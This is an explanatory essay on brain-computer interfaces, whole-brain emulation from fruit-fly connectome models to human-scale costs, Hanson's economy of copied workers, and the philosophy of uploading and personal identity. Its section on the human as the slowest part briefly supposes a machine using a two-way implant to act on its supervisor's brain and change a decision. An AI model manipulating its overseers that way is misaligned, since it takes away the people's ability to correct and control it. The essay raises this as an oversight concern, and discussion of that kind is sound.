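Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, accepts most of this. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he puts the information rate of human behaviour at 10 to 50 bits a second and calculates that a modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person decides to do. He even suggests that the part most in need of replacement may be "our thinking".

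He gives two reasons for building high-capacity implants anyway. The first is that a slow message may be hard to read. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to capture the few characters on a number plate. Similarly, an implant may need hundreds of electrodes to recover a few reliable bits from noisy neurons.

His other reason is that people want experiences as well as results. Angle imagines a game in which a player sees a picture of a cat or a dog and throws a basketball into the left or right hoop accordingly. The choice takes only one bit of information, and a blind, paralysed player could play by hearing "cat" and thinking "left" while a robot threw the ball. But that player would miss the pictures, the throw and most of the fun. Zheng and Meister had suggested that spoken descriptions and voice commands could serve many disabled people without an operation. Angle agrees that these are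 useful, but argues that people who have lost their sight want to see again, and that people who cannot move want to control their own limbs.

This is a good defence of ambitious medical implants, but it does little to show that implants would help people keep pace with machines. Seeing a richer world or controlling a robot arm more naturally would not make anyone decide faster. Kurzweil's version avoids this limit by adding artificial neurons that do some of the thinking, but that would take much more than a faster connection, and no implant has done it in a human brain.

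### Restoring abilities and adding new ones

There is real evidence that brain-computer interfaces can restore lost functions, but it comes from small trials. Besides Arbaugh and Harrell, the patients include a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, the first person to receive the Connexus implant. Paradromics announced in September that she had used it to talk to her grandchildren by phone in words she chose herself. Jiang also cites an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the brain gave a patient a sense of touch and improved his control of a robotic arm. Companies still have to show that the devices stay safe and keep working for many years. In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation, some of the implant's threads pulled out of his brain, and his scores fell until engineers improved the software.

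There is no comparable evidence that an implant can make a healthy person faster or more intelligent. The medical results do not automatically apply to healthy people, because the greatest gains come from bypassing a damaged pathway, which in healthy people still works. A brain-controlled cursor that works almost as well as a mouse changes the life of someone who cannot hold a mouse, but offers little to most other people. Brain surgery also carries risks of bleeding and infection, which are much easier to justify for a paralysed patient than for a healthy person.

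Advocates sometimes hope that implants could also write skills into the brain. Jiang objects that a pianist's skill depends on hand size, finger strength and years of correcting mistakes by ear, so it cannot be copied like a file. Stimulation might help someone learn faster, but they would still have to practise with their own body. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas would be easier to transfer.

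### Reading what the user has not said

Prediction might make a brain-computer interface faster than deliberate thought. The decoder could finish a sentence before the user has chosen the words, or act on a wish the user has barely noticed. Angle told Forlini that a future implant might detect what a hungry person wanted to eat and perhaps order it. Such a device would need access to mental activity that the user has not decided to share.

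Jiang distinguishes between what a machine can decode and what a person has authorised as their own expression. A word may become active in the brain because someone is reading it, considering it or trying not to say it. Confirming every decoded word removes much of the speed advantage, but without confirmation the device may publish a thought the user would have kept private, or attribute to them something they never meant.

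Researchers have already met a mild form of this problem. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy. The system could also pick up some numbers that volunteers counted silently without being asked to use inner speech. The team then designed a decoder that stayed locked until the user thought of a password, which it recognised more than 98 percent of the time. The password protects against accidental leaks, but not against a company or government that controls the software.

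Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who wrote a book on freedom of thought, told Forlini that thoughts and feelings are "your last space of true privacy". Farahany is especially concerned about work. An implant that helps an employee type could also record whether the employee was concentrating, and a two-way device could nudge a distracted employee back to the task. Farahany doubts that the public would tolerate punishment based on brain data, but people have accepted other kinds of workplace tracking. Some of this monitoring would not need surgery, since glia.ca lists headphones, already on sale, that measure electrical activity through the scalp and report on the wearer's focus and mental strain.

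Competition makes consent harder to protect. If Phoenix is right that people will accept implants because their colleagues have them, many will agree to share brain data to keep their jobs.

### When the human part is the slowest part

Musk and Altman want people to remain in control, so people have to make some of the decisions. Suppose an AI system can complete a task alone in 10 seconds, taking 100 steps of a tenth of a second each. If a person has to choose among about a thousand options at each step, each choice conveys about 10 bits and takes about a second, so the whole task takes 110 seconds. A faster connection between brain and computer would not help, because the person spends that second thinking. If the machine became ten times faster, it would need only 1 second alone, but the task would still take 101 seconds with a person making the choices.

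The team could save time by having the person make a single choice at the start. With the faster machine, the team would then finish in 2 seconds, but the machine would make nearly all the decisions. People who give instructions to AI agents already work this way, without implants.

In the mid-2000s, human-computer teams of the kind Vinge had proposed could beat the best chess programs playing alone. The programs have since become so strong that a human partner usually adds nothing and may make the team worse. However good brain implants became, companies or armies that compete as directly as chess players would have a strong reason to take humans out of their decision-making.

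Controlling a machine does not always require matching its speed. A person can refuse permission for a dangerous project with a single bit, and a slow supervisor may be enough if the machine reliably stops when told to. A keyboard would be sufficient for this, and the hard part is building a machine that obeys. A two-way implant might even weaken the supervisor's position, because the machine could use it to act directly on the supervisor's brain and change a decision.

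## Emulating a brain, from the fruit fly to the human

Whole-brain emulation would reproduce a brain in a computer, which could run it faster or make copies of it, whereas an implant leaves the brain thinking at its usual speed. Researchers have come closest with the fruit fly. They have mapped nearly all the connections in its brain, and a simple model based on the map correctly predicts some of the fly's behaviour. Nobody has emulated the brain of a mouse, which has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, or of a person, who has about 600,000 times as many.

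*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses the word "emulation" only for a model that produces the brain's behaviour through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on your diary might imitate your style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of your brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

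### From a preserved brain to a running model

Researchers usually start by recording the activity of neurons in the living animal, so that they can later tune and test the model. They then kill the animal, treat its brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, roughly two thousand times thinner than a human hair. An electron microscope photographs each slice in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

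Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two, so people have to proofread the result. In 2018, reconstructing a fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. The FlyWire project, which published a complete connectome of a female fly's brain in 2024, needed 33 person-years of proofreading for about 139,000 neurons, or roughly half an hour each.

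A connectome leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves. Electron microscope images show few of the molecules that make a synapse strong or weak. Researchers can infer some of what is missing. Software can often predict from the images which chemical a neuron releases, and larger synapses in the mouse cortex are reliably stronger. It is harder to infer the effects of neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that can influence neurons without passing through a synapse, or the rules by which connections change as an animal learns.

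The nematode worm *C. elegans* shows how much these omissions can matter. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, but no one has yet emulated it completely. One of the most advanced models covers 136 of the neurons and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards food.

To run a model, researchers must also choose how much detail to give each neuron. The simplest models treat it as a single point with a voltage, while others divide it into thousands of compartments. Researchers can then check whether the model predicts recordings they did not use to build it, responds correctly when they switch off particular neurons, and can control a body.

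### A fly model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the FlyWire connectome to model 127,400 neurons, about 92 percent of the fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same simple rules. If v is a neuron's voltage in millivolts, g is the input it is receiving and t is the time in milliseconds, then

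dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Without input, the voltage settles at −52. When a connected neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 for each synapse between the two if the sender is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52. With these values, a single spike can make the next neuron fire only if at least about 160 synapses connect the two, so a neuron usually needs to receive many spikes close together to fire.

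The team fitted only one number, 0.275, chosen so that a strong taste of sugar would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. All the other values came from the connectome or from earlier studies.

When the team stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The model's success therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring.

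The researchers then tested the model on living flies, using genetic engineering to make chosen neurons respond to light. They activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the 95 types it had predicted would have no effect also made the proboscis extend. The model was right 95 percent of the time, but predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87 percent. Its identification of 10 of the 14 types that made the proboscis extend is more impressive.

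The model also made a correct prediction that surprised biologists. Earlier research had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to mildly salty food. In the model, these neurons discouraged feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food. Experiments on real flies confirmed both results. In a test on grooming, the model correctly predicted which of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons would strongly activate a particular neuron, even though both groups connect to it directly.

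Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91 percent were correct, or 84 percent without the large screening experiment. Most of the predictions concerned feeding and grooming, two of the best-understood circuits in the fly. The model did worse with inhibitory neurons, partly because its neurons are silent until stimulated, which leaves no activity to inhibit. It also leaves out neuropeptides, hunger and learning. The results are good evidence that wiring explains a lot about simple reflexes, but the model is far from a copy of a fly's mind.

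### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the brain had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and that the fly performed several behaviours. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation research, Eon's chief executive then appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, works at Eon and owns shares in it.

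Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". One of them, Bates, told The Verge in remarks that Techyes reproduces that Eon had combined existing models of the brain and body without fully explaining its method. He added that the virtual fly does not fly, and he wanted Eon to compare it with real flies. He also complained that Eon had not explained a figure of 91 percent accuracy, which probably comes from the 2024 study. That study had no virtual body.

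The FlyWire map stops at the neck, so it leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which coordinates the legs and wings. Other software had to turn the brain model's signals into steps, and a viewer cannot tell from a video how much of the behaviour came from the brain model.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed how misleading such a video can be. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a network based on a worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained it by trial and error. The fly moved convincingly, The Transmitter reported, although worms have no legs. Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate, because training can produce it even when the wiring comes from another animal. The experiment does not undermine Shiu's earlier results, since he and his colleagues did not train their model to behave like a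 fly, and the model failed when they shuffled its connections.

A more complete map, which appeared in September, covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, including the connections between them. Within two days, the graduate student Evan Smith had used it, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to steer a fly in the video game Minecraft. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) concluded that whole-brain emulation was becoming possible as a personal project. But the map Smith used had taken ten years to make, with 44 person-years of proofreading.

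Other programmers connected the map to the game Doom, to a robot and to Bitcoin trading. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a complete loop from sensation to action. In Beat Saber, players slice blocks in time to music. The developer of the fly version admitted that the virtual fly had learned a single song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, points out that anyone can now damage or rewire the published network and see what changes. If the virtual fly plays just as well with scrambled wiring, the fly's brain is not responsible for its skill.

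### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex imaged by the MICrONS consortium. It contains slightly fewer neurons than a fly's brain, but about ten times as many synapses. By January 2025, people had proofread about 1,700 of its 120,000 neurons.

The table compares it with complete brains. The data sizes assume image points 10 nanometres wide, at two bytes each. The scanning times assume one of the fastest electron microscopes, running continuously at 200 million points a second.

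| | Fly brain | MICrONS sample | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 139,000 | 120,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Volume in cubic millimetres | 0.04 | 1 | 500 | 1.2 million |
| Image data | 80 terabytes | 2,000 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2.4 billion terabytes |
| Scanning time | 2 days | 2 months | 80 years | 190,000 years |

Twenty such microscopes could scan a mouse brain in four years. Scanning a human brain in ten years would take about 19,000. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, the microscopes alone would cost about $10 billion to $190 billion. The images would fill about a seventh of all the digital storage in 2025, although compression can already shrink such data by a factor of 128.

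Proofreading is another large expense. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $1 billion for a mouse brain. At the same price per neuron, a human brain would cost more than $1.2 trillion. Mammals' neurons are large and complicated, and checking just the nearby branches of one mouse neuron can take 40 hours. AI is quickly reducing this work. On high-quality images, a system called PATHFINDER made proofreading 84 times as productive, which would reduce the cost for a human brain to about $15 billion.

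Nobody knows how much computing power a human emulation would need. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation with estimates from 10^15 to 10^30 calculations per second, depending on how much biological detail matters. A single modern AI chip can reach the lowest figure. The highest would require hundreds of billions of supercomputers like El Capitan, one of the fastest in the world. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 for a human brain is near the bottom of the range.

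Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that, with fairly simple simulated neurons, one graphics chip could run a fly's brain and a small cluster could run a mouse's. They estimate that a human's would need a cluster on the scale of xAI's Colossus, which began with 100,000 chips. Moving data between the chips may be harder than doing the calculations. These estimates leave out long-term learning, so the emulated person could not form new memories.

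Lu and colleagues have already simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, using about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They estimated the connections from ordinary brain scans, which cannot show individual synapses, so the model does not reproduce any particular person's wiring.

Even a perfect map of a human brain would give researchers little information about what its neurons do. In mice, the best methods can record about a million neurons at once, but only near the surface of the brain and only twice a second. In people, implants record far fewer. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose studying small animals until researchers can predict a neuron's activity from its shape and chemistry, then applying the same rules to larger brains. This is the least certain part of the plan, because nobody has shown that such rules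 would work for an entire mammal's brain.

### What neuroscientists expect

An emulation of a particular person would also need that person's memories. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists by Andrew McKenzie, Emil Kendziorra and a co-author, about 70 percent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. The respondents did not agree on exactly which physical details matter.

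The survey also asked how likely it was that a brain preserved with chemicals and then deep cooling would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some of its memories. The median answer was 41 percent, but *How likely is brain preservation to work* reports that the answers formed two groups, one around 10 percent and the other around 75 percent. The median therefore hides a strong disagreement. Futurism wrongly reported that 40 percent of neuroscientists believed people would be able to extract such memories.

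*According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* reports that a typical respondent also gave about a 40 percent chance that a well-preserved brain could eventually be uploaded. The median forecast for a successful emulation was around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines in 2045, eighty years before the forecast for human emulation. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports that many neuroscientists consider mapping a human brain beyond current technology.

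Superintelligence could bring these dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so even a few thousand capable artificial researchers would greatly enlarge the field. They could write better tracing software, design faster microscopes and look for the rules that connect a neuron's structure to its activity, but they would still have to wait for scans and for experiments on living animals. This faster research is the usual reason for expecting uploading to follow the Singularity. The argument is plausible for the engineering, but it does not settle whether an emulation would be conscious or the same person as the original.

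### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Emulations might themselves cause explosive growth. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a future in which emulated people, or "ems", do most of the work. A company could train one em for a job and then make a million copies of it. Hanson expected this to become cheap enough within about a century, and thought the economy might then double every few weeks. In a talk on the book, he predicted that competition between copies would push their wages down to subsistence level, while retired humans lived on their investments.

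Hanson based his growth figures partly on history. *Brain emulation economies* (2015) divides the past into ages of foraging, farming and industry, and argues that each new age brought a sudden rise in the growth rate. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate that another such change would make growth 60 to 250 times as fast, so that the world economy would double in a week to a month instead of about every 15 years. But growth 60 to 250 times as fast would give a doubling time of three weeks to three months. The forecast also relies on only two earlier transitions, which is very little evidence for a third.

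Copying and speeding up have different effects. Suppose a company has enough computers to run either 1,000 copies of an engineer at human speed or ten copies at 100 times human speed. Both teams do 1,000 years of work in a year, but they suit different projects. If a problem takes ten years of thought and nobody can divide it up, the 1,000 slow copies still need ten years, while a fast copy finishes in about five weeks. If one of those ten years is spent waiting for laboratory experiments, the fast copy needs about 13 months.

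Whether the economy could double every month depends on how quickly a computer running an em can earn enough to pay for another. If the owners spend all their earnings on more computers and copies, then

doubling time in years = 0.69 × price of a computer / yearly earnings of an em

Suppose the computer costs $50,000, including its share of the factories and power stations it needs, and the em earns $100,000 a year after paying for electricity. The number of ems then doubles about every four months. To double every month, the computer would have to cost about $12,000. But ems' earnings fall as copies compete for work. If they fall to $25,000 and the computer still costs $50,000, doubling takes nearly 17 months. For the number of ems to double every month, the price of computers must therefore fall even faster than ems' earnings.

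The first human emulations would cost far more than that. If one needed a $600 million supercomputer, the price would have to fall by a factor of 50,000 to reach $12,000. That would take about 21 years if computing power per dollar doubles every 16 months, as in Kurzweil's more recent figures, or 39 years if it doubles every two and a half years.

### Objections to Hanson

Readers of Econlib (2016) disagreed about whether monthly doubling makes sense. One thought it perfectly reasonable because an em needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, though somebody still has to build all of these. Another joked that if ems and AIs bought poetry from one another, GDP could triple every day. The joke is a fair warning about GDP as a measure, because more trade between ems would not necessarily give anyone more housing or better medicine.

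A critical review on Econlib accepted the technology for the sake of argument but still found Hanson's reasoning not rigorous enough. Hanson predicts in detail how ems would live, including that they would form clans with their own copies and return to the religious attitudes of farming societies. Each prediction requires assumptions about culture and politics as well as the original one about technology, so the details are much less certain than the claim that copying would make labour cheap.

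The most serious problem for Hanson's forecast is that AI has advanced without copying brains. He expected ems to displace people from most jobs, but AI systems built almost entirely without connectomes already write most of the code at leading laboratories. The most advanced brain model predicts when a fly will extend its proboscis. Companies can already copy these AI systems and run them faster than human thought. If the systems reach human level across most kinds of work before anyone emulates a human brain, emulation will come too late to start an intelligence explosion.

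Much of Hanson's economic argument still holds after this change, because it depends on workers that companies can copy, whatever they are made from. Erdil and Besiroglu reached similar conclusions about artificial workers in general. Hanson's picture of em society is harder to apply, since a language model has no childhood and no human family or friends to miss.

Some people still want emulations because they hope that AI built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values. For that to help with the first superintelligence, researchers would have to emulate a human brain before other kinds of AI reached superintelligence, and those other kinds are currently far ahead.

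## Whether a person would survive gradual replacement or copying

Even if an emulation of your brain were perfect, we still wouldn't know whether it had any experiences or whether it was you. Philosophers often approach both questions through a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with an artificial part that receives the same signals and responds in the same way, so the rest of your brain carries on as before. They then replace the other neurons one by one until none of the originals is left. Nobody can do this. At one neuron a second, replacing a whole human brain would take about 2,700 years. To finish in 100 months, the surgeons would have to replace about 330 neurons a second.

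Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, compares gradual replacement with two kinds of scan. In a destructive scan, technicians freeze and slice the brain to make an emulation. In a nondestructive scan, they get the same information from a living brain and the original person stays alive, but no existing or foreseeable scanner could do this. In all three cases he treats consciousness and identity separately, because a machine might be conscious and still not be the original person.

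### Would experience fade away?

A being is conscious, in Chalmers's sense, if there is something it is like to be that being. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of, while biological theorists think it requires living tissue. No instrument can settle this disagreement, because researchers can measure what a brain does but not whether it is conscious.

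In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) used gradual replacement to argue for functionalism. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the ache of a headache.

1. Suppose that an artificial brain with exactly the same organisation as yours had no experiences at all.
2. A series of small replacements would lead from your brain to that one. Every brain in the series works in the same way, so its owner says and does the same things.
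3. Somewhere along the series experience disappears, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappears suddenly, swapping a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.
5. If it disappears gradually, somebody halfway along has faded experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red, but he sees only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise, but he hears a distant rumble.
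6. Joe is awake, attentive and rational, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. This is hard to believe, so experience probably does not fade, and the artificial brain is probably conscious.

Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. He concedes that experience fades when someone falls asleep, for example, but notes that the person's abilities fade too. He also considers patients who are blind but insist that they can see, and replies that their reasoning is damaged, whereas Joe's works normally.

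The weak point is step 6. Anyone who doubts that the fully artificial brain is conscious already disbelieves its claim to be, and has no obvious reason to trust Joe, half of whose brain is made of the same artificial parts. Joe's mistake seems incredible only if people still judge their own experience reliably after this kind of operation, and a sceptic need not grant that. The argument makes scepticism uncomfortable, particularly about someone with only a few replaced neurons, but does not refute it.

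The philosopher John Searle imagined a worse outcome, in which you notice that you are going blind as the silicon spreads and want to cry out, but hear your own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers has a good answer, which is that your remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the replacement, so nothing in your brain could be the new belief that you are going blind, or the panic.

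Chalmers's second argument addresses the possibility that an upload might be conscious but have different experiences from yours, such as seeing blue where you see red. If replacing the whole brain turned red into blue, replacing some particular tenth of it would have to change the colour you see by a noticeable amount. Surgeons could install an artificial copy of that tenth beside the original, with a switch between the two. Each time they flipped the switch, the colour you see when looking at an apple would change, yet you would notice nothing, because your brain would work identically either way. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe.

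He adds that nobody needs to perform the experiment, since we already know that the subject will report no change. We could also predict that an upload would say it was conscious, because a faithful functional copy of your brain would say so whether or not it was true.

### Simulated rain and living cells

Searle also denied that running the right program could be enough to produce a mind. A computer simulating a rainstorm makes nothing wet, and he saw no reason why one simulating a brain should be conscious. Chalmers replies that some properties do carry over to a simulation. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer does compute, because being a computer depends on how a system is organised. Searle's comparison therefore doesn't settle which kind of property consciousness is, but it does show that the accuracy of a simulation is not enough to infer that it is conscious.

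His objection applies more strongly to the two scans than to gradual replacement. Artificial neurons in your skull would exchange real electrical and chemical signals with their neighbours, while an emulation on an ordinary computer would consist of numbers that a processor updates. You could reasonably accept that a brain with artificial neurons is conscious and doubt that an emulation is.

Chalmers tries to close the gap with more replacements. He imagines swapping each neuron for a tiny person who follows that neuron's rules. The tiny people then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one of them does all the work. This is roughly how a processor runs an emulation, and he argues that if the organisation survives every step, so does the experience. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the whole argument. The philosopher Ned Block thought it bizarre that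 the population of China could form a single mind by acting out the workings of a brain. Chalmers answers that a mass of neurons does form a mind, even though that seems just as odd.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, rejects the thought experiment's premise. In his January 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he denies that anyone could replace even one neuron perfectly. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste left by their own metabolism. Seth concludes that a perfect silicon substitute would need a silicon metabolism.

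That seems too strong. A chip could fire at the right moments if it had a good enough model of the metabolism. It also isn't obvious that the chip must be perfect, since people lose neurons throughout life and remain conscious. But Seth's objection does limit what Chalmers can claim, because the fading-qualia argument covers only replacements that preserve the brain's organisation in fine detail. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is even consistent with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells could have the organisation that consciousness requires. The argument therefore offers little reassurance to someone considering an emulation that leaves out neuropeptides or long-term learning, as the current fly model does.

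Seth proposes that consciousness may depend on being alive. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, and we perceive its best guesses about what causes them. Its most important predictions are about the body, because it has to keep quantities such as heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. Emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside. Staying alive involves processes down to the chemistry of each cell, and Seth doubts that anyone can separate these processes from the material that carries them out. He also points out that an algorithm stays the same even if a million years pass between two steps, whereas a living body cannot pause. This point applies more to emulations than to artificial neurons in a working brain, because those neurons would have to keep time with their neighbours.

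Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, divides the views that computers can't be conscious into two kinds and finds neither fully convincing. The first is that computers can never match some ability that consciousness requires, but the leading scientific candidates, such as monitoring one's own mental states or combining large amounts of information, look like things a computer could do. The second is that a machine could match all of an animal's abilities and still lack experience because of what it is made of. Consciousness would then make no difference to how well a creature thinks or acts, which would be strange for such a central part of the mind. Schwitzgebel also thinks that intelligent aliens have probably evolved from other materials, and that it would be suspiciously convenient if only our kind of material could support consciousness.

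*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* counts Seth's position as intermediate because it reads him as allowing some flexibility about the material. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* supports more flexibility, noting that mammals, birds and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) evolved complex thought with very different brains. This is good evidence that one particular brain plan is unnecessary, but it isn't evidence against Seth, since all these animals are alive.

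Seth admits that he has no decisive argument and that he holds a minority view. He has shown that functionalism is an assumption, and that an emulation of a brain might not be conscious if that assumption is false, without showing that it is false.

### Machine consciousness in 2026

Experts also disagree about whether existing machines are conscious. Henry Shevlin, Google DeepMind's in-house philosopher, told Fortune in November that he expects a large share of researchers, perhaps most, to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. According to Prosthetic Gods' podcast interview *Are Chatbots Conscious?*, he does not expect a single decisive test. Researchers never found one for animals either, and relied on evidence that slowly accumulated about their behaviour and how their brains work. Another DeepMind scientist disagrees with him completely, arguing that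 manipulating symbols can simulate consciousness but never produce it, according to TMTPost's *DeepMind科学家万字长文*.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, is also sceptical. In September, Suleyman (2026) wrote in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AI systems "do not feel, experience, or suffer", and cited Seth in support of his view that consciousness is very likely biological. But in November he said that he would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*).

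These disputes are mostly about chatbots, and the answer could be different for uploads. The fading-qualia argument gives no reason to think that a language model is conscious, because a language model is not organised like a human brain. Suleyman doubts that language models are conscious partly because they have no drive to survive and keep themselves stable. That reason is weaker against an upload, which would include the brain circuits that regulate a body. However, if only living things can be conscious, neither a language model nor an upload could be.

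Suleyman's complaint about evidence does apply to uploads. He thinks the uncertainty that Anthropic's model Claude expresses about its moral status proves nothing, because Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes that status as uncertain. An upload would have an even more direct reason to say it was conscious, because it would be a copy of someone who said so.

### Would it be the same person?

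Even if the functionalists are right and uploads are conscious, that does not make an upload of you the same person as you. A twin who matched you molecule for molecule would have the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival would not save your life.

According to biological theories of identity, a person survives only as long as the brain or the living body does. Psychological theories require continuity of memories, intentions and character, with each mental state helping to cause later ones. On a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, if the relation is close enough.

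The hardest case is a scan that leaves the original person alive. Chalmers calls the person who was scanned Dave, the one who walks out BioDave and the upload DigiDave. BioDave and DigiDave both remember Dave's childhood and expect to go home to his house. They cannot both be Dave, because they would then be the same person, and they soon have different thoughts. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is only a copy when the original survives, it is hard to see why he would be Dave when the original is destroyed.

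A closest-continuer theorist accepts that an upload could be the original person. DigiDave, an upload of Dave, is Dave if nobody else has a better claim to be him. The drawback is that Dave's survival can then depend on what happens to somebody else. If a technician fails to destroy Dave's original brain, DigiDave is not Dave, even though nothing about DigiDave himself is different.

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit argued that we should care about psychological continuity and connectedness rather than identity. He considered a person whose two brain hemispheres, each able to support that person's mental life, are transplanted into different bodies. If only one transplant succeeded, we would say that the patient had survived. If both succeeded, the patient could not be identical to two people, but the outcome could hardly be as bad as death. Like the psychological theorists,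 Parfit valued memory and character, but he did not need to decide which successor was the original, because psychological continuity and connectedness can hold between one person and two successors.

The table assumes that the upload is conscious in every case.

| View | Gradual replacement | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that leaves the original alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | the person probably dies, perhaps by degrees | the person dies | the person survives in the original body only |
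| Psychological | the person survives | the person survives as the upload | both have a claim, but they cannot both be the person |
| Closest continuer | the person survives | the person survives as the upload | the person survives in the original body only |
| Parfit | what matters continues | what matters continues | what matters continues twice |

Parfit imagined a scanner that makes a healthy copy of a person but damages the original's heart, leaving the original a few days to live. On his view, dying in this situation is about as good as ordinary survival, because someone with the same memories and plans will carry on. Many people find this hard to accept. Someone who would still be terrified has at least an instinct that something besides continuity matters, although Parfit thought such instincts were mistaken.

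Walker's *Personal Identity and Uploading* offers a compromise based on the difference between a type and a token. Two printed copies of a novel are two tokens of one type, and burning one copy does not destroy the novel. Walker concedes that uploading loses the token but says it saves the type, which may be worth the loss. This would comfort someone who mainly wants their projects finished or their family looked after, but a person who wants to wake up tomorrow cares about the token.

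Philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34 percent favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent a biological one. The survey included a question about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter, but none about uploading. Thirty-eight percent said the person would survive, and 31 percent said the person would die. Even among those who favoured a psychological view, 22 percent called it death. Fewer might well say that a person survives a destructive scan and upload, because the duplicate in the survey had a living brain.

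### A hundred small steps

Survival seems much more plausible if the replacement is gradual. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with artificial parts every month. After one month he is surely still Dave, and one more percent never seems enough to turn him into someone else. If Dave is the same person each month as he was the month before, then the fully artificial Dave after 100 months is the same person as the original.

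Someone who rejects this has to say which replacement killed Dave. If the steps were small enough, it would be the replacement of a single neuron, and since everyone loses neurons, any of us might have died last week without noticing. The better reply is that survival comes in degrees and Dave gradually ceases to exist. Many ordinary changes happen this way, such as going bald, where no single lost hair makes the difference. But Chalmers asks why we should think Dave is ceasing to exist at all, when our bodies constantly replace the matter in our brains and nobody thinks this is killing us.

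Replacing neurons with chips is only partly comparable to the body's ordinary replacement of its matter. Most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime and replace their own molecules. A biological theorist can argue that an organism stays alive when it renews its own parts but slowly dies when surgeons exchange them for chips. Ordinary replacement shows that people can survive the loss of their original matter, but it doesn't settle whether they can survive the loss of their living cells.

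Chalmers then imagines speeding up the process. If Dave survives a replacement that takes 100 months, it is hard to see why he would not survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds. The limit of this series is an instant replacement of the whole brain, which closely resembles a destructive scan. So if Dave would survive gradual replacement, perhaps he would survive the scan too.

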